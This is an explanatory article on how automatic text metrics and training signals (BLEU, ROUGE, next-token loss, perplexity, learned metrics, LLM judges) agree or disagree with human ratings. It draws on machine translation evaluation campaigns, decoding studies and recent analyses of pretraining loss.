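# When training signals and automatic scores for text disagree with human judgment

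## Scores, human ratings and how their agreement is measured

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Its developers mostly want to know whether people who read the whole text find it good, but asking people is slow and expensive. They therefore train and test the model with numbers that a computer can calculate, such as the probability the model gives to each next token, or the share of words its output has in common with a text that a person wrote. Researchers have studied how well these numbers substitute for human judgment since the early 2000s, first in machine translation and summarisation and later for chatbots.

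An automatic score can serve as a metric, which grades existing text, or as a training signal, where the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model to improve the score. Training is the more demanding use, because some of the changes that raise the score do not improve the text. Developers now train chat models partly on rewards, which are scores from a second model that has learned from people's choices between whole responses. These rewards reflect human judgment much more directly than a word count does. The central question is whether they avoid the failures of older signals or repeat them at the level of whole responses.

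### One sentence, several scores

Much of the evidence comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose organisers run a yearly competition and collect human ratings and automatic scores for the same translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a system translates the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") as "I don't speak Spanish!" The translation's score in the example is 25 out of 100.

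Next-token loss is calculated from the probabilities a model gives to the correct words. Suppose a model in training reads the Italian and gives the four words of the correct English, "We don't speak Italian", probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 (counting each word as one token). The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, here 1.04, and the perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 2.83. A model that predicted every word with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. The loss measures only how well the model predicts words someone else wrote, so it doesn't assess the model's own writing.

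A word-overlap metric grades the output by counting the words it shares with a reference, which is a human translator's version. On a crude count, "I don't speak Spanish" shares two of its four words with the reference and scores 0.5, although the translation is wrong. "None of us speaks Italian" gets the meaning right but shares only one of its five words, so it scores 0.2. Real overlap metrics such as BLEU (for translation) and ROUGE (for summaries) also count longer runs of words and pool many sentences, which helps, but they still reward shared wording. In their survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) note that almost all the common metrics for generated text compare it with references, and that a few references cannot cover all the good answers. Such metrics are less suitable for more open-ended tasks.

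Three newer kinds of score don't rely on counting. A learned metric is a neural network trained on many outputs and their human ratings to predict the rating of a new output. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare texts. A reward model is trained on human choices between responses and gives a whole response one number. Any of them could in principle rank "None of us speaks Italian" above the sentence about Spanish. All these signals are meant to match a holistic judgment, which is a person's verdict on the whole text.

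### How people rate text

That verdict depends on how raters are asked for it, and the usual method has changed several times. WMT began in 2006 with separate scores for adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning) and fluency (whether the language is sound). In 2008 it moved to ranking two or more outputs against each other, which took less effort and produced better agreement among raters. In 2017 it switched to Direct Assessment, a slider from 0 to 100. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) describes how the slider was used in the 2019 round. Raters judged how adequately each translation conveyed the meaning. The organisers discarded raters who failed control items and rescaled each remaining rater's scores to allow for harshness or leniency. A system's score was the average of these rescaled ratings, typically 1,500 to 2,500 of them.

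MQM, short for Multidimensional Quality Metrics, asks for no overall verdict at all. Trained experts mark every faulty stretch of the translation, name the type of error and call it minor or major. The usual formula then produces the score:

MQM score = −5 × (major errors) − 1 × (minor errors)

An expert who marked "Spanish" as a major error, and "I" and the exclamation mark as minor ones, would give the example sentence −7. The method is thorough but expensive. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) put its cost per segment (the unit raters score, usually a sentence or a paragraph) at up to about ten times that of Direct Assessment. They also point out that the formula ignores length. A passage with two major errors scores −10, but the same passage repeated twice in one segment scores −20, though the translation is no worse.

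The ESA protocol keeps the error marking but drops the formula that calculates a score from the marks. The rater marks minor and major errors, then gives the segment a score from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible. In the English–German data collected with ESA, "I've entered the burrata dimension" was translated with a verb for typing something in, and it scored 70. A sentence about collards, kale and chard was translated as one about cabbages, kale and lard, and it scored 17. The burrata example shows why an overall score is useful. The wrong verb brings the wrong auxiliary with it, so the rater marked one mistake in two places. A formula counts both marks, while a person giving an overall score can see that they are the same mistake.

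Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on 12 translation systems and one human translation, which gave 78 pairs to rank. ESA ranked 94.9 per cent of the pairs in the same order as an earlier, high-quality MQM campaign, and a fresh MQM run agreed with that campaign equally often. Scores computed only from the errors marked in ESA, without the raters' overall scores, agreed less often. The overall scores therefore added information that the marked errors lacked, at least with these raters, who were bilinguals and translators rather than MQM specialists.

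By 2025 WMT used ESA for 14 of its 16 language pairs and MQM for the other two, with the ESA slider labelled "broken" at 0, "flawed" at 33, "good" at 66 and "perfect" at 100. The newest variant, contrastive ESA, shows raters several translations of the same document on one screen. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) also describes the scores in more detail. A score of 45 to 60, for instance, means that the text conveys the main ideas but is usable only after substantial revision. Professional translators rating English to Japanese translations took 77.8 seconds per segment when they saw one translation at a time and 53.7 when they saw three. The average gap between two raters' scores for the same translation also fell from 20 points to 17, which is still wide and limits how closely any metric could follow a single rater. WMT (2026) now ranks automatic metrics by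 their correlation with contrastive ESA scores.

Outside translation, people mostly compare two texts and choose the better one. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors do this with two models' answers. Choosing is easy and needs no scale, but it gives less information than a rating. If both answers are bad, the choice doesn't show how bad they are. Zouhar and colleagues explain that a model that happens to meet only strong opponents looks weak on its raw wins, so unless every model meets all the others equally often, the organisers need a statistical model to estimate each one's strength. An average of ratings is simpler to interpret. Pairwise choices still matter here because reward models learn from them.

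### Measures of agreement

Take five translation systems. Raters have scored many outputs of each, a metric has scored the same outputs, and the table gives the averages.

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 31 |
| B | 71 | 30 |
| C | 72 | 31 |
| D | 73 | 30 |
| E | 40 | 15 |

Pearson's correlation, written r, measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1. With h and m for a system's human and metric scores, and h̄ and m̄ for their averages over the systems,

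r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √( Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)² )

The r of 0.99 for the five systems depends heavily on system E, which supplies 312.5 of the 389.6 points in the numerator because it lies far below the average on both scales. Without E, r falls to −0.45. The metric separates E, which is obviously bad, from the other four systems, but it ranks those four, the ones somebody might seriously want to compare, in an order that runs mildly against the raters'.

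Kendall's tau ignores distances and looks at pairs of systems. Call P the number of pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders. If no scores tie, tau is (P − Q) divided by the number of pairs, and N systems make N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Ties call for a correction, which Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, write as

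tau = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + T) × (P + Q + U) )

where T counts the pairs tied only in the metric and U those tied only in the human scores. The example has ten pairs. Five agree, three disagree, and two are ties in the metric, so tau is 0.22. Without system E, one pair agrees, three disagree and two are ties, and tau is −0.41. Tau never came near the false comfort of 0.99.

Pairwise accuracy, the simplest of these measures, is the share of pairs in which the metric and the raters score the same system higher. In the example, it is 5 out of 10 with system E and 1 out of 6 without it, counting the metric's ties as misses. When there are no ties, tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so both measures always rank metrics in the same order. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5 on average.

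A pair counts as a full hit or a full miss even when the raters themselves can hardly separate the two systems. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, dealt with this by bringing in confidence. For two systems, they swap the labels on the two translations of each segment at random, do this 1,000 times, and note how often the shuffled scores produce a gap at least as large as the real one. That fraction is a p-value. If it is 0.01, the scores strongly favour the first system; at 0.99 they strongly favour the second, and at 0.5 they do not separate them. Doing this once with the human scores and once with the metric's gives two p-values for each pair, and soft pairwise accuracy is the average over all pairs of

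1 − | p(human) − p(metric) |

Suppose the human ratings give strong evidence that A beats B (p = 0.01) and the metric gives only weak evidence of the same (p = 0.40). Pairwise accuracy gives the metric full credit, while soft pairwise accuracy gives it 0.61. If the p-values are instead 0.45 and 0.55, the ratings and the metric both show almost no difference between A and B, but in opposite directions. Pairwise accuracy then gives the metric 0, and soft pairwise accuracy gives it 0.90. Soft pairwise accuracy also separates metrics better. On the 2022 English–German data, 21 metrics shared only 11 distinct values of pairwise accuracy, but each had a different value of soft pairwise accuracy.

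WMT has officially used most of these measures. Thompson and colleagues recount that the organisers used Spearman's rank correlation until 2013, then changed to Pearson because ranks penalise every inversion equally, however close the systems are. In 2021 they moved to pairwise accuracy, partly because outliers such as system E distort Pearson. Like Spearman, pairwise accuracy ignores the size of a difference, which the soft version, official since 2024, was meant to fix. A very poor system can still raise a metric's score under both pairwise measures. Each pair that includes it counts no more than any other clear win, but the metric gets an easy point for each one, as it does four times with E in the example.

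### Weak systems and close races in real data

The five systems are invented, but the effect is common. Mathur and colleagues looked for outliers in the 2019 WMT results, using a rule that outliers cannot distort. They measured how far each system's human score was from the median score, then divided that distance by 1.483 times the median distance. Any system with a result above 2.5 counted as an outlier. In the example, E's result is about 21, and the rule keeps the other four systems. They then computed Pearson's r with and without the outliers. Here are some of their results for BLEU and for YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with its source sentence instead of a reference.

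| Translation | Metric | Systems, all / outliers removed | r, all systems | r, outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | BLEU | 22 / 20 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | YiSi-2 | 22 / 20 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | BLEU | 11 / 9 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Lithuanian–English | BLEU | 11 / 10 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gujarati–English | BLEU | 11 / 10 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| English–Russian | YiSi-2 | 12 / 11 | −0.77 | 0.13 |

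The second row shows the same pattern as the invented example, but in real data. Two weak systems out of 22 produced a correlation of 0.92 for a score that had no relation to quality among the other 20. When Mathur and colleagues drew random samples of ten English–German systems, every metric they plotted had a correlation above 0.97 whenever the sample included the worst system, so the correlation was almost no help in judging which metric was better.

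An outlier can also make a metric look worse than it is. In Gujarati–English, most metrics scored the outlier too high, and removing it raised their correlations. But that error was real, and leaving out the outlier would hide it, so it is useful to have the correlations both with and without the outlier.

Weak systems cause part of the difficulty, and strong systems with nearly equal scores cause the rest. The organisers of the 2019 round found that in seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation fell towards zero or below it as they narrowed the comparison to the best four systems. Mathur and colleagues moved a window of four systems down the whole ranking and found that the correlation varied widely throughout, so the drop at the top does not show that metrics get worse as translations get better. In German–English, BLEU agreed perfectly with the raters on the systems ranked second to fifth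 but completely disagreed with them on the top four. Four points are too few for a reliable Pearson's r, and chance decides much of the order when systems are close. A high correlation across systems of widely varying quality is therefore no evidence that a metric can rank similar ones, which is what researchers need metrics to do. Published papers typically claimed gains of one or two BLEU points, and by this analysis a gain of that size matched a real improvement about half the time.

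The same problem is more severe in summarisation. Deutsch and colleagues used two collections of news summaries with human ratings, SummEval with 16 systems and REALSumm with 25. Over all pairs of systems, the ROUGE-1 score (overlap of single words) had a tau of 0.45 on SummEval and 0.73 on REALSumm. When they kept only the pairs whose ROUGE-1 scores were within half a point of each other, tau fell to 0.08 and 0.0. At a tau of 0.08, ROUGE-1 puts about 54 pairs in 100 in the same order as the human ratings. Recent summarisation papers had reported an average improvement of half a point over earlier systems, so ROUGE was little better than chance at confirming a typical claim of progress.

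Deutsch and colleagues say this is a best estimate from limited data. SummEval has about 24 close pairs, and its human ranking is also uncertain, since two random samples of the rated articles gave rankings that agreed at a tau of about 0.8 to 0.85. Some of the apparent failure may therefore be due to the ratings. Years of rising ROUGE scores may still reflect real improvement, because gaps of five or ten points did track quality, and many small gains, some real and some not, can add up to a gap that large.

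### Whole systems and single texts

The comparisons so far have measured system-level agreement, which averages each system's scores over all texts and then correlates the averages. Segment-level agreement compares the scores of individual outputs. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) gives the usual method for summaries. For each source text, one correlates the metric's scores with the human scores across the systems that summarised it, then averages those correlations over the texts. If one instead pools all outputs before computing the correlation, a metric can agree better with human scores by giving higher scores to summaries of easy sources, without distinguishing good summaries from bad ones for the same source.

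A metric can compare systems well but single texts badly, because its errors on single texts largely cancel when scores are averaged. Suppose system A is truly better than system B by 2 points, and the metric's error in judging the difference on any one sentence has a standard deviation of 20 points. On a single sentence, the metric scores A higher about 54 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 sentences, the standard deviation of the error in the average shrinks to 20/√1000, or 0.63 points, and the metric scores A higher more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

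Averaging cancels scoring errors only if they are random. If a metric consistently scores one system's outputs too high or too low, the error remains however many scores are averaged. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, explain that automatic metrics can score so many outputs that the variance of the average is tiny, which leaves bias as the remaining error. Dai and colleagues cite a clear case from 2022. Summaries by GPT-3, an early large language model, scored much lower on automatic metrics than those by smaller models trained for the task, yet people who saw the two side by side preferred GPT-3's. Scoring more summaries would have made the metrics' averages more precise without correcting the ranking.

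In the 2025 WMT round, a metric could do well at ranking systems and poorly at judging single segments. The organisers measured system-level agreement by soft pairwise accuracy. For segments, they compared translations of the same source and counted the share of pairs on which metric and rater agreed, including agreement that two translations were equally good. (Ties are rare between system averages but frequent between single outputs, and a metric needs a threshold below which a difference counts as a tie.) GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge, got 0.849 for systems and 0.489 for segments, and Claude 4 got 0.833 and 0.352. Because the two levels use different measures, it is better to compare each score with that of a control than to subtract one from the other. The control that Lavie and colleagues included, which scores only the source sentence, got 0.509 for systems and 0.193 for segments. Claude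 4 was in the second rank for systems and the thirty-first for segments, while chrF, a simple count of shared character sequences, was in the fourth for systems and the second for segments.

Translation studies usually find high agreement at the system level and low agreement at the segment level, but this pattern does not always hold. Shimorina (2018), in *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, compared three overlap metrics with human ratings of short texts that nine systems had generated from database facts. With each system as one data point, only one of the nine combinations of metric and rating criterion reached statistical significance. With each sentence as a data point, all nine did, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.73. Much of the difference comes from sample size, since only a strong correlation is significant with nine data points, while even a modest one is significant with about two thousand.

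Segment-level agreement also determines how useful a metric is as a supplement to human raters. Gao and colleagues propose rating a small sample by hand, scoring a large one automatically, and using the hand-rated sample to correct the metric's bias. The saving depends on how well the metric's score differences between two systems correlate with the human ones, segment by segment. The share of human ratings saved is roughly the square of that correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter. Agreement on single texts matters even more in training, because each response gets its own reward and the model learns from it before any averaging over a test set.

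### Three kinds of divergence

When a score and human judgment part ways, then, it can happen in different ways, and they call for different evidence.

In some cases a metric has no correlation with human judgment to begin with, as with YiSi-2 on English–German once the two weak systems are removed. Correlation can also drop when a metric is used on a new kind of text. Dai and colleagues report that metrics that check a summary's facts, through automatic questions or tests of logical support, correlated with human judgment at 0.45 to 0.59 on news but at −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical text. Ordinary human ratings are enough to reveal these problems if they cover the kind of text on which the metric is used.

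In others, the score *correlates with human ratings across systems but not across single texts*. Given a thousand outputs, it picks the better system, but it is a poor guide to the quality of any one output. That is good enough for choosing a system, but not for filtering individual answers or rewarding them in training. A system-level correlation doesn't show whether the score is reliable for those uses.

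The last kind is *correlation that fails once the score is optimised*. The metric agrees with human ratings on ordinary text, but developers then train or select systems for a high score. Text that the metric overrates becomes more common in the output, and errors that used to be scattered become a bias in favour of those systems. Lavie and colleagues found signs of this in 2025, when some of the competing translation systems had been tuned on automatic metrics. They recomputed the system-level results using only general-purpose language models and public translation services, which were unlikely to have been tuned this way. Agreement with human ratings rose from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET-22, a learned metric and a likely target of such tuning. For chrF, which few developers still optimise for, it went from 0.789 to 0.786. This is not a controlled experiment, because dropping systems changes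 the comparison in other ways too, but a general change in difficulty is an unlikely explanation because chrF's agreement barely moved.

Correlations measured before a system is optimised against the score cannot reveal this last failure, because they include none of the text the system writes afterwards. Detecting it requires new human ratings of that text.

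## Next-token loss and the quality of generated text

Developers usually begin by training a language model on next-token loss. This loss does not measure the text the model itself writes, so researchers have to judge that text separately to learn whether a low loss goes with good writing. Their results seem to conflict. A model's most probable text is often very bad, yet models with a lower loss have tended to be better.

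### What the loss counts

For a text of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

L = −(1/n) × Σ log q(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the model gives to token yₜ after the tokens before it. A token with a probability close to 0 adds a very large number to the sum. The formula has no term for how much the meaning of the text depends on a token.

Take the sentence "The drug did not improve symptoms", and two models that differ only in the probabilities they give to "not" and "improve".

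| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "not" | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Cost of "not" | 0.105 | 1.204 |
| Probability of "improve" | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Cost of "improve" | 1.609 | 0.223 |
| Summed cost | 1.71 | 1.43 |

At the word "improve", Model A spreads the remaining 0.8 of its probability over synonyms such as "relieve" and "ease", so its uncertainty there is harmless. After "The drug did", Model B gives a probability of 0.7 to words other than "not". A few of those words would keep the meaning (as in "did little to improve"), but others would reverse the trial's result. Model B still has the lower loss, although it is more likely than Model A to drop the negation.

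Training also corrects errors without regard to meaning. A standard model converts raw scores for the possible tokens into probabilities, and each training step raises the correct token's raw score in proportion to 1 − q. For model A, 1 − q is 0.8 for "improve" and 0.1 for "not", so most of the correction goes into a choice between synonyms.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this would not matter. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* that minimising the loss is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the information lost when the model's distribution replaces that of the training text. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and a model that reached zero would drop negations as often as the writers did. Real models do not reach zero, and two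 of them can have the same divergence, one because of errors in wording and the other because of errors in fact.

### Poor examples and accumulating errors

A model that imitated human writers perfectly would also copy their mistakes. Suppose that one in ten summaries of a drug trial wrongly leaves out the word "not". A model that gives "not" a probability of 0.9 and the erroneous version 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33 at that word. A more reliable model, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, has a higher average loss of 0.47. The loss is lowest when the model makes the error as often as people do. This was one reason researchers began to train summarisers on people's preferences between summaries instead of on written examples alone.

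Errors can also build up when the model writes. In training, it predicts each token after text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Suppose that at every step a model gives a total probability of 1 per cent to tokens that no competent writer would use there. This adds only about 0.01 to the loss, but if the model samples 200 tokens from its distribution, the chance of at least one such token is about 87 per cent. The model then continues a text unlike those it saw in training, and further mistakes may become more likely.

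Repetition is a clear case of one mistake making the next more likely. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to compute the perplexity of 2,786 passages from carefully edited Wikipedia articles. They then repeated the last five tokens of each passage. The average perplexity was 50 after one repetition, 22 after three and 8 after twelve, which means GPT-2 gave the later copies high probability. A model that always picks the most probable next token can therefore get stuck in a loop after repeating a phrase a few times.

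### The most probable text

A trained model outputs only probabilities, so developers also need a decoding procedure to turn them into text. The obvious choice is the text with the highest probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. No program can check every candidate, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. Translation systems have mostly used beam search, which extends only a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step and drops the rest.

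*Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, distinguishes two causes of bad translations from beam search. In search errors, the procedure misses the most probable translation. In model errors, the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. Since beam search examines so few candidates, one would expect search errors to cause most of the bad translations.

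Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, tested this by using exact search to find the most probable translation of each of 2,169 sentences of English–German news. They first ran beam search to get an initial translation, then searched the remaining possibilities. They abandoned any partial translation that was less probable than the best complete one found so far, because adding tokens can only lower a translation's probability.

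| Search | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Most probable translation missed | Empty output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0.0% | 51.8% |

For just over half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty except for the end-of-text marker. Beam search gave usable translations only because it failed to find these empty ones. A wider beam reduced search errors, which made the translations too short and lowered BLEU.

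An exact search for the most probable translation can return an empty one even if the model considers it very unlikely. If a good 40-token translation has an average probability of 0.8 per token, its total probability is 0.8 to the fortieth power, or about 0.00013. An empty translation with a probability of 0.0002 is therefore more probable. With random sampling, the model would return an empty translation for only one sentence in 5,000. This flaw would add only about 0.0002 to the loss on the entire sentence, even though it determines the result of an exact search. Stahlberg and Byrne's results are consistent with this calculation. They found that the empty translation was the most probable one for almost all source sentences longer than 40 tokens.

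When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty output by requiring translations to be longer than a quarter of the source, many were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. Fixing the length solved the problem. On the 48 per cent of sentences where they could complete this experiment, exact search scored 37.0 BLEU when restricted to the length of the beam-search result, the same as beam search itself, and 37.9 when restricted to the length of the reference. So in translation, most of the harm came from comparing the probabilities of long and short texts. BLEU is a weak substitute for human readers on differences as small as 0.9 points.

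Models can also rank translations in the wrong order for reasons other than length. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) lists a model's ten most probable translations of one English sentence. The empty translation ranked first and the best one ranked tenth, below some poorer translations of normal length. Most of the ten began much as the reference translation did, so the model could produce the right words but gave them the wrong probabilities.

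In open-ended writing, the usual failure is repetition. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, report that Holtzman and colleagues had found that the most probable continuations degenerate into extreme repetition. To measure how quality changes with probability, Zhang and colleagues chose 100 GPT-2 continuations, ranging from very improbable to very probable, and had crowdworkers rate each on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Average ratings rose with the log probability of the text up to −58.09 and fell beyond it. They call this the likelihood trap.

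In their examples, text was poor when its log probability was too high or too low. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons' good start to a football season, a continuation with a log probability of −74 discussed the team and its players sensibly. One with −14 added half a sentence and then copied the prompt word for word. For another prompt, a continuation with −229 was a string of garbled names. GPT-2 wrote 30 tokens each time, so a preference for short outputs cannot explain these results.

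Ratings fall as probability rises past the turning point, but fewer than 0.5 per cent of the model's ordinary samples were that probable. A researcher who collected only ordinary samples would therefore see ratings rise with probability, and might conclude that maximising probability was a good idea. But a decoding procedure that searches for high-probability text can reach the range where ratings fall. Next-token probability is thus an early example of a score that correlates with human ratings until someone optimises it.

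Zhang and colleagues tried to keep the useful part of the correlation with selective sampling, a method that discards every continuation beyond the turning point and favours the more probable ones among the rest. They compared it with three common methods that choose one token at a time, using more than 38,000 ratings of almost 10,000 samples. Selective sampling did poorly even though it excluded the continuations beyond the turning point. When quality mattered more than variety, the best method was nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the smallest set of most probable candidates that covers a chosen share of the total probability, such as 90 per cent. This removes the many implausible tokens but keeps some randomness.

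### The expected-information explanation

A model trained on human text can write less like a human when it picks the text to which it assigns the highest probability, because the most probable sequence can be atypical. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet a real sequence has about 60 heads. A perfect model of the coin would also rank all heads first, because any particular mixed sequence is less probable, even though mixed sequences are far more probable together.

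Meister and colleagues apply this idea to language. They measure the information in a text y as its negative log probability,

I(y) = −log q(y)

and the expected information is the average of I(y) over texts drawn at random from the model, which is the model's entropy H(q). For the coin, using natural logarithms, 100 heads contain 51 units of information while the expected amount is 67. Their hypothesis is that text which people find human-like has an information content close to the expected amount, in an interval from H − ε to H + ε. Texts with much less information are dull, and those with much more are hard to follow.

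They tested the hypothesis on stories that a version of GPT-2 wrote from short prompts. For each prompt, they estimated the expected information from 100 random samples. They then generated stories with several decoding methods, including beam search and nucleus sampling, and paid five people to rate each story for fluency and naturalness. The lowest-rated stories tended to contain much less information than the model's random samples, while the human-written and top-rated stories clustered around the expected amount. The pattern also held for information per token, so length alone didn't explain it.

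For each prompt, Meister and colleagues took the human story and the three stories with the highest ratings, and counted how many fell within one standard deviation of the expected amount. The share was significantly higher than for random samples from the model. Stories within this range also had higher ratings on average than stories outside it.

This is good evidence that information content and quality are related, but the decoding method influences both. Beam search produces low-information stories that also repeat themselves, and readers may dislike the repetition rather than the low information content. Bad text can also meet the hypothesis's condition. Suppose model B from the drug example gives "improve" a probability of 0.2 right after "did". The false sentence "The drug did improve symptoms" then contains only about 0.18 units more information than the true one, and both could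 easily fall in the same interval.

The two rating studies also differ somewhat on how probable the best text is. Meister and colleagues put it near the average information of the model's samples, whereas the turning point that Zhang and colleagues found was more probable than 99.5 per cent of samples. One possible reason is that the explanation assumes a model close to the true distribution of human text. GPT-2 gave too much probability to nonsense, which would raise the average information of its samples above that of good writing. Good text would then be more probable than the average sample, and with a better model it should be closer to the average.

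### Perplexity as a quality score

Some researchers also use perplexity to grade finished text. They run the text through a separate language model, such as GPT-2, and treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency. This catches garbled sentences, which have very high perplexity, but it has several problems at the lower perplexities typical of modern output.

A passage's length alone has a large effect on its perplexity. Wang and colleagues found that many passages of fewer than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, although they came from the same well-edited articles as longer passages with much lower values. In one example, two sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77 and 188 separately, but 61 together. These figures imply that the second sentence has a perplexity of about 40 when it follows the first, because the added context makes its words easier to predict.

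Repetition can lower perplexity even when it ruins a text. After Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens three times, the average perplexity was 14, compared with 412 for the original passages. A few extreme values inflate the 412, so the share of passages in which perplexity rose or fell is more informative. Perplexity should rise when a text is damaged, but it did not rise in any of the passages. Repeating a single token also lowered the average, though perplexity rose in about 70 per cent of passages. Removing the final punctuation mark, which most readers would hardly notice, raised the average from 169 to 280 on the full set of passages.

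Instead of collecting human ratings, Wang and colleagues assumed that the articles were good and that meaningless repetition made them worse, which is reasonable for changes this crude. When the differences are subtler, low perplexity can even be a sign of a worse text. Nguyen (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, gives the example of a story in which a girl takes the yacht to school. "Yacht" is much less probable than "bus", so it raises the sentence's perplexity, but it makes the story more interesting. Nguyen also imagines a shop's chatbot that says the shop is open at weekends and then that it is closed on Saturday. Each sentence is fluent, and perplexity does not reliably reveal the contradiction.

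### Loss and progress between models

Next-token loss agrees better with human judgment when researchers use it to compare models instead of texts. In 2020 the developers of Meena, a Google chatbot, found that models with lower perplexity tended to get higher human ratings. This is direct evidence for the loss, because people rated what the models wrote, while perplexity measured how well the models predicted human conversation. If models share training data and split text into tokens the same way, a difference in perplexity mostly reflects how well they have learned.

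In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argues that most techniques for building AI systems harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki proposes that developers use perplexity as a common measure of progress. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, pretraining. It measured them all on the same unseen text from its own computer code.

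Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2 per cent a year, then by about 14 per cent a year. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that the loss measures prediction and not success at tasks, but finds it remarkable how well it still tracks the models' perceived performance.

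The agreement is much looser for the period before 2026 alone. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers found that the recent acceleration does not appear in two indices that combine many capability tests. The researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long output, for instance to reason in steps, and that this ability can improve while the loss hardly changes.

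Loss figures also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose the total loss on a passage is 100. A model that divides the passage into 50 tokens has an average loss of 2.0 per token, while an equally good model that divides it into 40 longer tokens has an average of 2.5. OpenAI changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published figures may not be adjusted for this. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove the problem.

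Differences in training data are harder to correct for. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with various combinations of the methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Because the models had learned from different text, Patel and Han compared them on ten sets of test questions rather than by loss on a fixed dataset. At the largest computing budget they used, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same is true of larger models, better data is the main source of progress and also makes losses difficult to compare. For example, OpenAI's test text is code, so a model trained on more code could have a lower loss on it without being better at other kinds of writing.

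Unlike Meena's, the OpenAI comparison uses capability indices that come from tests, many of them with correct answers, and readers may judge a text by other qualities. The figures support using the loss to measure what a base model has learned, but they are much weaker evidence that people will like the text it writes.

### Ranking models and ranking texts

Loss can predict quality well across models even though probability predicts it badly within one model, because loss uses the probability that a model gives to human text, while the likelihood trap concerns the probability that it gives to its own. A model with a very low loss has a distribution close to that of human writing, so its random samples should resemble human writing. Its single most probable text can still be bad, just as the most probable sequence under the best possible model of the coin is 100 heads.

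If this explanation is right, a better model should produce better samples, but its most probable text may not improve. Stahlberg and Byrne's results allow a rough check, using BLEU scores under beam search to measure translation quality. Their best model scored 31.7, and the empty translation was its most probable output for 25.8 per cent of sentences. The next scored 30.3, with 51.8 per cent, and the two weaker models scored 28.8 and 28.6, with 41.2 and 47.7 per cent. The best model had the lowest percentage, so improvement may help, but the second-best had the highest. Four models are too few to settle how this percentage is related to translation quality, and a proper test would use the loss instead of BLEU.

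Comparing decoding methods on a single model is a clearer test, because the loss stays the same. Zhang and colleagues used the same GPT-2 model in all 20 configurations that they compared, yet the human ratings differed. The configurations ranged from drawing tokens at random from the model's full distribution to always taking the most probable one. Loss can measure how well a model predicts text, but the quality of the text it generates also depends on the decoding method. Using loss to predict which model will write better therefore makes sense only if developers decode from the models in a similar way or choose a suitable method for each.

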